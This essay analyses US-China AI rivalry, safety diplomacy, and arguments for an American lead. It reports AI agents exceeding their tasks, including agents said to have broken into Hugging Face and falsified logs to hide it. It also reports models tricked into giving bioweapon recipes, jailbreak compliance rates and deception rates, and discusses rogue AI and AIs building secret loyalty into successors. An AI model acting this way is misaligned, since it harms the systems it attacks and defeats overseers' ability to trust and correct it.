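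In October 2026 researchers with roots in California reported that a "fleet" of AI agents linked to Tencent was seeking information from a map app. Tencent said some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways while it was evaluating other companies' models, but that it had found no deliberate targeting or coordination. American security companies said models from Moonshot had gone online when they shouldn't have and could be tricked into giving recipes for biological weapons. But Khaleej Times reports that some Chinese companies are deliberately reducing their models' hacking abilities.

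Most of the alarming incidents have happened at American labs, so it is odd to treat recklessness as a specifically Chinese problem. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. But American companies have more capable models and disclose more, so a simple count of incidents doesn't show that they are more careless than Chinese ones.

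### The sceptical case

Sceptics, including some in China, think Westerners read far too much into Chinese safety documents. They say Beijing publishes agreeable principles after many international events and few people in the industry pay attention to them. They also point out that a government can regulate its nuclear power stations strictly while having no intention of giving up its warheads. In their view, Western optimists who hope for a treaty are also mirror-imaging, because they assume that Chinese officials who worry about AI worry about the same things as people in Berkeley.

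This criticism was stronger in 2023, when sceptics could describe Concordia as the only significant safety group in China. Since then the government has added the risk of losing control of AI to official guidance, and Chinese universities, start-ups and a major state-backed laboratory have begun working on catastrophic risk. The comparison with nuclear power still holds. No Chinese rule limits how powerful a model a company may train.

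However, the Chinese government could want an agreement without sharing the fears of AI safety researchers in Berkeley. The CCP worries a great deal about social stability, and an American AI that escaped control could threaten that as much as a Chinese one. A limit would work just as well if the two governments accepted it for different reasons. But a fear of instability leads most naturally to rules about what chatbots tell the public, and those rules do nothing to slow the training of more powerful systems.

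China's position in the race is a bigger obstacle. If everyone stopped today, the United States would keep its lead, and Chinese leaders who want to catch up would see stopping as accepting defeat. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. But a country that expected to fall further behind would gain from a freeze. Beijing's interest in a deal therefore depends partly on how it thinks the race is going, and defenders of an American lead base an argument on this dependence.

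No American government has offered a pause, so nobody has seen whether China would exploit one. It is reasonable to fear that a rival would, but people who are certain that Beijing would exploit a pause, or that it would reciprocate, are guessing.

### What the two governments have done

At Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that misuse or loss of control of AI could do catastrophic harm. In 2024 China co-sponsored an American-led United Nations resolution on safe AI. It did not sign the governments' statement at that year's Seoul summit, though the Chinese company Zhipu joined the pledges for companies. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva that May, and in November Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The nuclear agreement is the most specific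 of these steps, but it probably required little of either side, because neither is known to have wanted to hand those decisions to a machine, and neither can easily check that the other is complying.

Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 produced two further agreements, for a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and for a channel to warn each other of incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording. The dialogue's American name is therefore not evidence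 that Xi believes in superintelligence.

InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announced channel had no starting date, and that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. McGuire thought these limited results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow.

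In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries had established the dialogue and were setting up the channel. He also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes him directly in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). An exchange about testing would go further than a hotline because it would deal with accidents before they happen.

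Trump and Xi were due to settle the channel's details at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. It isn't clear whether they did. They met for an hour on the 19th, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they held hands, hugged briefly and planned to meet again in Miami in December. At the summit, Trump promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, while Xi and other Asian leaders said countries should regulate the technology and share it fairly, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). Xi's position sounds more cooperative, but it also suits China's interests, because China can't buy the best chips.

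Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its chip controls. The new rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, it requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Xi still met Trump, and the Chinese account of their talks didn't mention AI chips. Beijing seems willing to keep talking while Washington restricts China's access to chips, at least when the talks require little of it.

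### What would count as cooperation

Signing a declaration is weak evidence that a government will cooperate, because one that meant to cheat would sign it too. Stronger evidence would be a step that would hurt or embarrass a government that meant to cheat.

The incident channel offers an early test of cooperation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites in either country.

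Neither China nor the United States is fully ready to alert the other to a serious AI incident, and the United States has at least as much work to do. China already requires companies to report incidents, which official guidance classifies by four levels of severity, but its system was built largely around content and ordinary security. In the United States, California requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Under both laws, the reports go to state authorities, not to the federal officials who would have to call Beijing.

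If the channel opens, how Beijing and Washington use it will reveal more about whether they are serious about cooperating than its existence will. Beijing could warn Washington about misbehaving Chinese AI agents before researchers in California found them, and Washington could warn Beijing when American agents got into a Chinese system. Either warning would mean admitting a failure to a rival, which a government that only wanted good publicity would avoid.

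It would also be informative if DeepSeek published its dangerous-capability tests, or if a Chinese company held back a profitable model because it had crossed a red line. The strongest evidence would be each side letting the other count the chips in its largest data centres or check what was being trained there. Some moves would be ambiguous. For example, if China restricted foreign access to its best models, as officials were reportedly considering in July 2026, it might be trying to protect the world from misuse or to keep a commercial and military advantage.

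The two governments could run an incident channel with very little trust, because each would want to know whether a cyberattack was ordered or accidental. They could also keep racing while using it. A joint limit on training would require both to give up something they want and let the other verify compliance. Neither has publicly offered to do so.

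## Would a future led by Chinese AI be worse, and by whose standards?

Anyone who wants the United States to race has to believe that a Chinese win would be much worse than an American one. Critics suspect cultural bias in this belief more than anywhere else, partly because advocates so often state it without defending it. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that the free world's survival is at stake. Alexander also assumes in Astral Codex Ten that the free world should get powerful AI first.

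In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025) asked LessWrong whether anyone had written a justification for assuming that AGI under the Chinese Communist Party would be worse than AGI under the US government. He is a citizen of neither country and wanted to know what life would be like for a non-citizen under each. Six months later, *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, 2025) gave a fairly systematic answer on the EA Forum. OscarD, an Australian with many more ties to America than to China, began by asking whether his support for the United States was just selfish.

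### The case for preferring America

OscarD is roughly a utilitarian, so he cares about how well lives go. He admits that the CCP would look considerably worse to someone who valued democracy or human rights for their own sake.

He starts by playing down some familiar complaints about the CCP. He calls the persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans deeply tragic, but expects nearly everyone in a CCP-led future to be culturally Han Chinese, so that such persecution would affect a tiny share of people. He thinks repression might ease, because the party would have less to fear from protest if its superintelligence made revolt impossible. He also thinks a superintelligence could plan an economy well enough to avoid another Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign that ended in mass famine. He tentatively concludes that the average person would live fairly well.

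The argument about minorities leaves out that their persecution is some of the best evidence of how the party treats people who can't resist it, and under a CCP superintelligence nobody could. The argument about repression is also weak, as OscarD partly concedes, since entrenched authoritarian governments have rarely become less repressive. A party with nothing to fear would need less surveillance, but AI would make surveillance very cheap, so the party would have little reason to stop.

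OscarD mainly objects that a CCP-led future would miss the chance of something far better than a fairly good life for most people. He thinks the best futures need much more moral change of the kind that extended concern to peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. His impression is that most of this change began in the West, that moral philosophy is stronger there, and that Western countries are more likely to extend moral concern to animals and perhaps to digital minds. He also thinks liberal democracies take new ideas more seriously than a state where a few leaders hold all the power.

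He adds that a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, which would leave little time for safety work, and that fewer people in China understand the risk of losing control of AI. He finds the effect on the risk of war too unclear to judge. Overall, he is fairly confident that an American-led future would be better by his values, but quite uncertain how much better.

### Claims about culture

The essay's weakest claims are about moral philosophy and moral progress. When a reader asked for a citation, OscarD called the claim about philosophy "more vibes-based". He hears about excellent Chinese science but not excellent Chinese philosophy. He also said that what he hears is very Western-tinted, which is a good reason to distrust the impression. Scientific work reaches foreign readers through equations and English-language journals, but someone who doesn't read Chinese could miss a great deal of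 philosophy.

He also measures moral progress partly by how common his own views are, namely longtermism, utilitarianism, effective altruism and concern for all sentient beings. The West does well by this measure, but these ideas mostly developed in Western universities. Another commenter, Joseph Chu, pointed out that the Mohists, followers of Mozi, held a view very like utilitarianism more than two thousand years earlier.

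Wei Dai, a well-known writer on these forums, replied that the West also has more of the beliefs OscarD would hate, such as the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment. The researcher David Althaus then reported a survey that seemed to show the reverse, with 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsing such punishment, compared with 10 to 14 per cent of Americans. His team had kept only 1,084 of 2,980 responses across all countries surveyed, and Wei Dai suspected that the Chinese respondents had been less careful. A co-author answered that the main results held up without the attention checks. Even so, the gap may be as small as two percentage points, and it is very weak evidence of what the Politburo would do with a superintelligence.

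The evidence on animals and charity is no better. A commenter on Tomás B.'s post claimed that China has practically no concept of animal welfare. Someone else cited Buddhism and said that 14 per cent of Chinese people are vegetarian, but the first commenter could find a figure of only 5 per cent, about the same as in America. On charity, OscarD cites a ranking in which Chinese people gave 0.03 per cent of GDP and Americans 1.44 per cent. He sensibly puts little weight on it, because many people in China expect families or the government to do what charities do elsewhere.

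His best evidence is Taiwan, which shares much of China's heritage but, he thinks, does much better on liberalism, pluralism and new moral ideas. He concludes that the problem is the CCP's system of government more than "Chinese values". But if that is right, the claims about Western philosophy and Western kindness to animals add very little to his case.

### Claims about institutions

The case for American leadership can rest on institutions rather than on Americans being better people. Erich Grunewald, replying to Tomás B., argued that voters, courts, a free press and non-profits could restrain an American AI project, while the CCP could hide its mistakes, as it suppressed information about the origins of Covid. Another commenter objected that the top AI companies publish little wherever they are. That is a fair complaint about companies, but an American journalist can publish a leaked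 memo without going to prison, which is probably not true of a Chinese journalist.

The ability to correct errors matters a great deal with a technology nobody understands well. Voters can remove a leader without first persuading him that he is wrong. When someone asked on the EA Forum how confident members were that America should develop AGI first, China's one-child policy came up as a counterexample to good Chinese government. The policy is a poor explanation for China's low birth rate. One reply noted that births per woman fell from 6 to 2.7 between 1970 and 1977, before the policy began, as officials pushed up the age of marriage. But it is a good example of how far the state will intrude on private life when nobody can vote it out.

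The party can change course. A commenter called titotal complained that OscarD treated its current values as fixed, although the worldview of China's leaders has changed massively several times in a century. But change can be slow. The most important correction, the turn away from Mao's economics, came only after Mao died. OscarD replied that a superintelligence could lock in a ruler's values, in which case even the ruler's death might not bring a change.

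Some people expect the CCP to share the wealth from AI more fairly, since it is at least nominally communist. Jackson Wagner, who commented in several of these discussions, answered that Xi is openly hostile to what he calls "welfarism" and prefers to spend on industry and national strength. OscarD worries that once people's work has no economic value, a state will look after them reliably only if they have political power, which favours a democracy as long as it remains democratic.

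### Repression in China and American conduct

The United Nations human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. The government has also crushed the opposition in Hong Kong and censors the internet throughout the mainland. Nothing in America today is comparable to the police state in Xinjiang. Wagner thinks it exceeds anything the United States has done to its own citizens, but that is doubtful given slavery and the treatment of Native Americans. AI would probably make a police state like Xinjiang's worse, because a government that can automate policing and censorship no longer depends on the willingness of police and censors to obey.

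Foreigners have reason to judge the two countries by how they act abroad. On the EA Forum, an Indonesian replied that in 1965 the United States supported General Suharto's rise to power, during which at least half a million people died in an anti-communist massacre. American democracy did not protect them. China has fought fewer foreign wars than the United States in recent decades, but a commenter in *About the US vs. China argument* asked whether that was because the Chinese are more peaceful or because America is more powerful. If the reason is mostly power, China's restraint is weak evidence about how it would act with a decisive strategic advantage.

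Ben, another commenter on Tomás B.'s post, found American values more appealing but saw a danger that they might make an American AI more likely to try to run the world. Ben argued that Americans tend to think democracy is right for everybody, whereas Chinese leaders may be content to let foreigners live by philosophies they consider inferior, as long as those foreigners pose no threat. But a universal ideal also gives outsiders something to appeal to. In the comments on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, JenniferRM argued that Americans have often betrayed their ideals but have also used them to put things right, as when they ended slavery. She thought many Americans would accept an elected world parliament and that the CCP never would.

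JenniferRM treated Donald Trump as an accident of a bad voting system, but Michael Dickens, another commenter, strongly suspected that neither Trump nor Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would respect democracy if he controlled an AGI. A third commenter thought the best argument for America was that someone more ethical would soon replace Trump. The case for America based on its institutions therefore depends on timing, since an election is a safeguard only if it comes before a president has AI that could keep him in office.

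A follow-up essay on LessWrong in June 2026 argued that China would not win the race, and that the outcome wouldn't be much worse if it did. Its author accused the White House of using AI in illegal wars and for hacking, and of being open to using it for mass surveillance. One reader warned him not to confuse an administration with a state, but the author thought American foreign policy had changed little from one president to the next. He also admitted to being "a little hand-wavey" about what the CCP might do with more powerful AI, which is a serious gap in an essay comparing the two countries.

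OscarD answers these worries by saying that a risk of autocracy is better than an existing autocracy. He is right, but the size of the risk matters. If America had a one in three chance of becoming a dictatorship with AI, much of its advantage would be gone.

### Whether anyone could steer it

This question matters only if someone can control a superintelligence. Tomás B. assumed for the sake of argument that someone could, though he is pessimistic himself. Vladimir Nesov replied that the outcome would be close to a random draw whichever country started the intelligence explosion. One EA Forum member compared the race to a game of chicken and didn't care which driver was accelerating. But unless loss of control is nearly certain, it is still worth asking who would be in charge if things went well. A 50 per cent chance that nobody controls the AI would only halve the importance of the choice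 between governments.

The two countries might also differ in how likely they are to keep control of AI. The June 2026 essay argues in China's favor that a party obsessed with holding power should be the last to tolerate a rival intelligence. Its author thinks officials inside companies could watch for a rogue AI, but he also brings up Chernobyl. An official who reports a problem may get blamed for it, and a Chinese engineer whom the party ignores has no safe way to tell the public. The party probably has a stronger motive than the American government to stop a rogue AI, but it may be less likely to hear about one in time.

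Tests of the models don't settle the question. In early 2025 Cisco found that DeepSeek's R1 failed to block any of the harmful prompts Cisco tried, while Meta's Llama 3.1 failed on 96 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-4o on 86 per cent. The two American models differed more from each other than Llama did from DeepSeek. The 2026 essay also looked for signs that training a model to censor makes it better at lying, and found none. In one comparison the Chinese model GLM-5 deceived 14.5 per cent of the time and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B about 47 per cent. Neither result is strong evidence about the best models of late 2026.

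Even an obedient superintelligence might not preserve the government that built it. Mitchell Porter pointed out that neither the *Communist Manifesto* nor the *Federalist Papers* made any provision for "intelligent agents with the power of a god".

### Rule that nobody can end

The most important objection to the contrast between democracy and dictatorship is that whoever controlled a superintelligence could overpower a democracy from within. Katzke and Futerman raised this objection, as did a commenter called sanyer. Another commenter, mako yass, thought such a plot would need too many researchers willing to commit an obvious crime and trust one another. Sanyer answered that the researchers could be AIs, which a chief executive could order to build secret loyalty to himself into later models. Dictators have always needed soldiers and clerks, who sometimes refuse orders, but a dictator with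 enough AI might not need them.

In that case the character of a few individuals would matter more than their country's constitution. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher long associated with effective altruism, suggested asking how those people would decide what to do, and whether they would try to become wiser. According to OscarD, Alexander has argued elsewhere that people shouldn't care much whether a company, the American government or the CCP controls such a future. OscarD disagrees because he thinks the three differ in how willing they would be to reflect and change their minds.

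A democracy could also fall later. An EA Forum member who grew up in Hong Kong calculated that a system with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each period has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 459 periods. That is 4,590 years if each period lasts ten years, and the calculation assumes that the risk never decreases. Countries have often recovered from dictatorship, but a ruler with an unbeatable AI might make the first fall permanent. Permanent rule by anyone is therefore a greater danger than the difference between the two governments today. That difference still matters, because a country with working courts and elections has some chance of stopping a takeover, while in China a few people already hold most of the power.

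### Judging another country's government

Moral relativists hold that right and wrong depend on a culture's own standards, while universalists hold that some standards apply to everyone. An Australian in one of the EA Forum discussions observed that an average North Korean might also want an AGI built on North Korean values. This is a good warning against trusting one's own side, but it doesn't show that all governments are equally good. North Korea gives its citizens little chance to compare its values with others, and most people would think worse of it for that.

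Cultures disagree about charity, family duty and how much individuals owe the group, but much less about whether it is bad to starve or to disappear into a camp without a trial. Many of the people who object to the CCP's conduct are Chinese, including the protesters in Hong Kong, and calling their objections Western denies them a say in their own culture. Strict relativism would also rule out foreign criticism of America. If outsiders can't judge a government, Indonesians can't condemn Washington for supporting Suharto.

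A better test for bias is whether people apply the same standard at home. Someone who describes surveillance as tyranny in China but as security in the United States is biased, however bad Chinese surveillance is. OscarD does fairly well on this test when he discusses factory farming, where he criticises both countries. He does less well on philosophy, where he mostly favours people who think like him.

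### From a ranking to a race

People can think very badly of the CCP without wanting to race. In the EA Forum discussion *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, one participant called the Chinese government inhumane and all undemocratic governments illegitimate, but still feared that inflammatory rhetoric about China would do more harm than good. Arepo, replying to OscarD, thought it possible both that the Chinese government is worse for people's welfare than most liberal democracies and that the harm from raising tensions to stop it winning would far outweigh the benefit.

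In the earlier worked example, preferring an American win only requires v, the value of a Chinese win, to be below 1. If China would also slow down, racing made sense only if v was below 0.5. OscarD's view could give a very low v, since he thinks a pleasant future might be worth far less than an excellent one. But that view also lowers the value of most futures after an American win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only excellent futures count, and that the chance of one is 20 per cent after an American win and 10 per cent after a Chinese win. Then v is 0.5. If the risk of an American autocracy cuts the 20 per cent to 12, v rises to 0.83.

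A race can also erase the advantage it is meant to protect. R S, in the comments on Tomás B.'s post, imagined that the chance of doom was 15 per cent with American AI and 22 per cent with Chinese AI. If the United States cut corners to win, it could easily add those seven points to its own risk. Grunewald, who prefers AGI development in the United States, added that people almost never get to choose between American and Chinese AGI. A more realistic choice is whether China reaches AGI three to six months after the United States or six to twelve months after.

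## Why do defenders want the United States to keep a lead?

Defenders of an American lead in AI agree that China shouldn't get ahead, but they want the lead for different reasons. Some want the United States to reach superintelligence first and think slowing down is foolish. Others want a lead large enough that the United States could slow down to make its AI safe without being overtaken. A third group has a more modest aim, which is to keep advanced chips out of China without asking American companies to go any faster. The groups are easy to confuse because many of their members support the same export controls. If the United States were two years ahead, the first group would press on, while the second would use some of that time for testing and research. The third would say that the United States hadn't needed to hurry to get there.

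In September 2026, Donald Trump dismissed calls to slow AI development because "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed. This reasoning depends on whoever builds the AI being able to control it, since a country that lost control of its own superintelligence would gain nothing from having built it first. The more careful defenders of a US lead start from the danger of losing control.

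### Aschenbrenner's case

Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that the free world must win the AI race, but he wants to use part of its lead for safety. In Situational Awareness, he compares superintelligence to the weapons of the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, yet the American-led coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The war killed 292 coalition troops and between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner thinks a technological lead of 20 to 30 years made the difference. If superintelligence compressed decades of military research into a few years, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks this would hold even against a nuclear power, but the comparison can't support that claim because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

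Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could prevent the race, because a country could gain too much by cheating. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a few secret extra ones would have made no difference. In a world with no warheads, the first country to build some could threaten everyone else. Aschenbrenner thinks an AI treaty would be as fragile as that disarmed world, since a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. His argument holds only if a few months would be enough to gain that advantage, and if inspectors and satellites would miss the data centres.

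Aschenbrenner thinks that without a treaty, a lead is the main way to gain time. America could use part of its lead at a critical moment, perhaps by delaying for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or by moving a large share of its compute from making models more capable to making them controllable. A six-month delay would leave America eighteen months ahead if it started with a two-year lead, but could put China four months ahead if the lead were only two months. He expects that nobody would risk the delay with such a short lead.

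Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI.

Aschenbrenner says he favours democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants people to keep the ability to correct their mistakes. This is a much better argument than "our side should rule", because someone who distrusts American values could accept it.

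### Whether America would spend its lead

A lead makes AI safer only if the country that holds it is willing to use some of it to slow down. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Trump has argued against slowing down because the United States must not lose its lead. A president who won't risk a lead of several months may not risk one of two years either, especially if he believes that a two-year lead would bring world dominance.

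American companies also compete with one another. A company that is two years ahead of China but two months ahead of its nearest American rival can't safely slow down alone, so someone would have to make them all slow down together. The leader needs to know how far ahead it is, too. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise. A government that estimated its lead at four to twelve months could safely give up at most four.

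Another problem with the deal is that China would have to accept a promise of non-interference from a country that could break it at any time. Aschenbrenner expects China to agree because it would have no better option by the time of the deal. Before then, it could still attack American data centres, and he admits that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous". Other countries might also unite against a power that seemed about to dominate them, as states often have in the past. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an EA Forum post, argues that describing AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world he predicts more likely.

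### The entente strategy

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposed that a coalition of democracies should hold the lead, not America alone. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, scale up its AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use military superiority as a stick and offer the benefits of AI as a carrot to any country that supported its strategy for promoting democracy. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would do better to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". If everything went well, the result could be an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand. He called the strategy his current guess and allowed that the advantage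 might be temporary.

That phrase is some of the best evidence for the charge of Western bias. Many people in Washington remember 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up, as a triumph, but a ruling communist party could only read an eternal version of it as a plan for its own removal. Amodei also hoped that AI could give dissidents everywhere an adviser that dictators could not block, one as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped topple Serbia's Milošević government. Many people in China might be glad of such an adviser, but a Chinese official who had read both essays would have good reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference.

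The left-wing magazine Current Affairs complained that Amodei has a "shockingly simplistic" view of international relations, in which good democracies must stop bad autocracies. That is a little unfair, since he wrote in the same essay that injustices happen in democracies all the time. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, also lists a "rogue corporate actor" next to a dictator among those who might use AI to seize power. Still, the entente strategy deals much more with restraining China than with restraining the democracies that would enforce it.

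Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, calls the strategy fundamentally flawed in *The AGI Entente Delusion* and says it is against America's own security interests, whatever one's ethics or geopolitics. Even an American nationalist could agree with him if hurrying towards superintelligence would probably leave nobody in control of it. In another post, Tegmark describes a split in the AI-safety community, where one camp thinks superintelligence is inevitable and so wants its own side to build it safely. Amodei thinks loss of control is a real risk but denies that it is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". The case for keeping a lead is stronger if loss of control is less likely.

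### Anthropic's two futures for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* paper makes the most detailed argument for a lead. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that the paper came out on 14 May 2026, while Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating export controls.

The argument starts from America's lead in chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Aschenbrenner had guessed in 2024 that China could make ample chips within a few years. Anthropic also cites an estimate that stricter export controls would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Yet it says only that the best American models are "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones.

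It attributes the small gap partly to the talent of Chinese researchers, but mostly to Chinese companies' access to American chips through smugglers and data centres abroad. Prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. According to the *Financial Times*, Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in South-East Asia. Anthropic calls this evasion, but the controls at the time covered only the sale of chips. Washington moved to extend them to remote use in November 2026.

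The other leak is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from another developer's model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic wants Washington to close the loopholes in the chip controls, deter distillation, and promote American AI abroad. It thinks these steps could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months, so that an American model released in 2028 would have no Chinese equal until 2029 or 2030. If Washington does nothing, Anthropic expects Chinese models to stay only a few months behind, Beijing to put them to use faster than America does, and Huawei and Alibaba to sell cheap AI to much of the world.

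Anthropic doesn't show how it reached 12 to 24 months, but a rough calculation gives a similar figure. If the compute behind the best models grows fourfold every year and nothing else matters, an elevenfold advantage is worth about 21 months. But American compute belongs to rival companies. If four of them split it equally while China pooled all of its own, each would have 2.75 times as much as the Chinese project, a lead of only about nine months. The assumptions are crude, but they show that Anthropic's forecast depends on how each country divides its chips as well as on how many it has.

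Anthropic also argues that a lead would make AI safer, because close competition pushes companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments hesitate to regulate. It adds that Chinese companies are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations. An American government centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. That comparison probably makes American models look safer than they are, since two of them failed most of Cisco's similar test in 2025.

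The claim about pressure is plausible, but the gap with China is only one source of it. In Anthropic's preferred future, several American labs still compete at the frontier, and its paper doesn't explain what would stop them from rushing one another. The American lead also keeps growing in that future, though it would shrink if America were using it to take more time over safety. Neither future includes an AI that escapes control, which is odd given that Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic because they worried about safety.

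Finally, Anthropic says that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead. This makes some sense, because a country that expects to fall further behind has more to gain from a mutual limit. But the country in front has less reason to offer one, and Anthropic gives no example of a large lead producing an agreement. The talks of autumn 2026 haven't shown that a bigger lead would make Beijing concede more.

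### The replies to Anthropic

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing about AI, replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He accused Anthropic of religious dogmatism and disputed seven of its assumptions.

Ding's best objection concerns how quickly a better model turns into national power. Anthropic says a government could put a new military capability into the field "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten earlier technologies with many uses, including electricity, and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than dramatic new weapons. If AI spreads like that, a lead of 12 to 24 months in models matters much less. America would also lose much less by slowing down, which people who want a lead for safety's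 sake should welcome.

Hacking is the main exception. An attacker doesn't have to retrain an army to use a model that finds flaws in software. With early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, Mozilla fixed more security bugs in Firefox in a month than in all of 2025. One of Ding's readers also complained that he dismisses the possibility that AI could improve itself. Ding does consider it, but he answers with an OpenAI software project in which three engineers had to spend their Fridays cleaning up after the AI, which is weak evidence about far better systems.

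Ding also disputes Anthropic's fear that China would put equally good models to better use. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and he has found that China is well behind in sharing technology between its civilian and military industries. This weakens Anthropic's second scenario, in which China wins by putting AI to use faster. He is also right that more than two outcomes are possible. Perplexity, an American start-up, already offers its subscribers a Chinese model from Moonshot, so the world may not divide neatly into American AI and Chinese AI.

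Some of Ding's other points are weaker. He says that Amodei's forecast slipped from 2026 or 2027 to 2028, but Anthropic only says it expects transformative AI "to have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with 2027. He questions whether a large lead is safer by quoting the paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman on teams that cut corners, but the sentence he quotes is about adding more teams. In the same paper's model, a leader takes more precautions when it is further ahead of the second-best team, which supports Anthropic. Ding also mentions that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books. That makes the company look hypocritical about copying but doesn't show that Chinese labs aren't copying its models.

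He concedes that China's rules on reporting software flaws might give the government early access to a Chinese model like Mythos. He also accepts that tighter chip controls might be worth having less cooperation with China, provided that people admit the tradeoff. American chips might one day help inspectors verify an agreement, but they can't do that in China if China has to use its own chips.

The Chinese state press mostly attacked Anthropic's motives. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) described Anthropic's paper as lobbying and said the company wanted to belittle and weaken Chinese competitors and sell more abroad. It noted that Anthropic had advertised for geopolitical analysts at up to $295,000 a year, and that its models cost dozens of times as much to use as DeepSeek's. The newspaper expressly set aside the merits of Anthropic's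 proposals and offered no evidence against the claims about smuggled chips and fake accounts. The price gap gives Anthropic a motive to exaggerate, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's claims are false.

### Amodei's turn towards slowing down

In early 2025, Amodei wanted America to build quickly as well as hold China back, and he called in the *Wall Street Journal* for "proactive development efforts" along with strong export controls (Amodei, 2025). A year later, at Davos, he and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were open to slowing down a little if Chinese companies agreed to do the same, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*.

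Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further that September, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives two reasons for his view, that AI systems had begun to help build their successors and that AI agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their task in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. He wanted outside evaluators to work permanently inside each company, companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and a limit on speed, and governments to attempt global coordination.

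He remained firm on China, insisting that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He still wanted limits on chips and chip-making equipment, better protection against theft, and action against distillation. He also accepted that the size of America's lead limits how far the democracies can slow down. In May his company had hoped the lead would grow. He still wanted a lead, but now he proposed giving up some of it to slow down. The plan for companies to slow down together also adds a step missing from the May paper.

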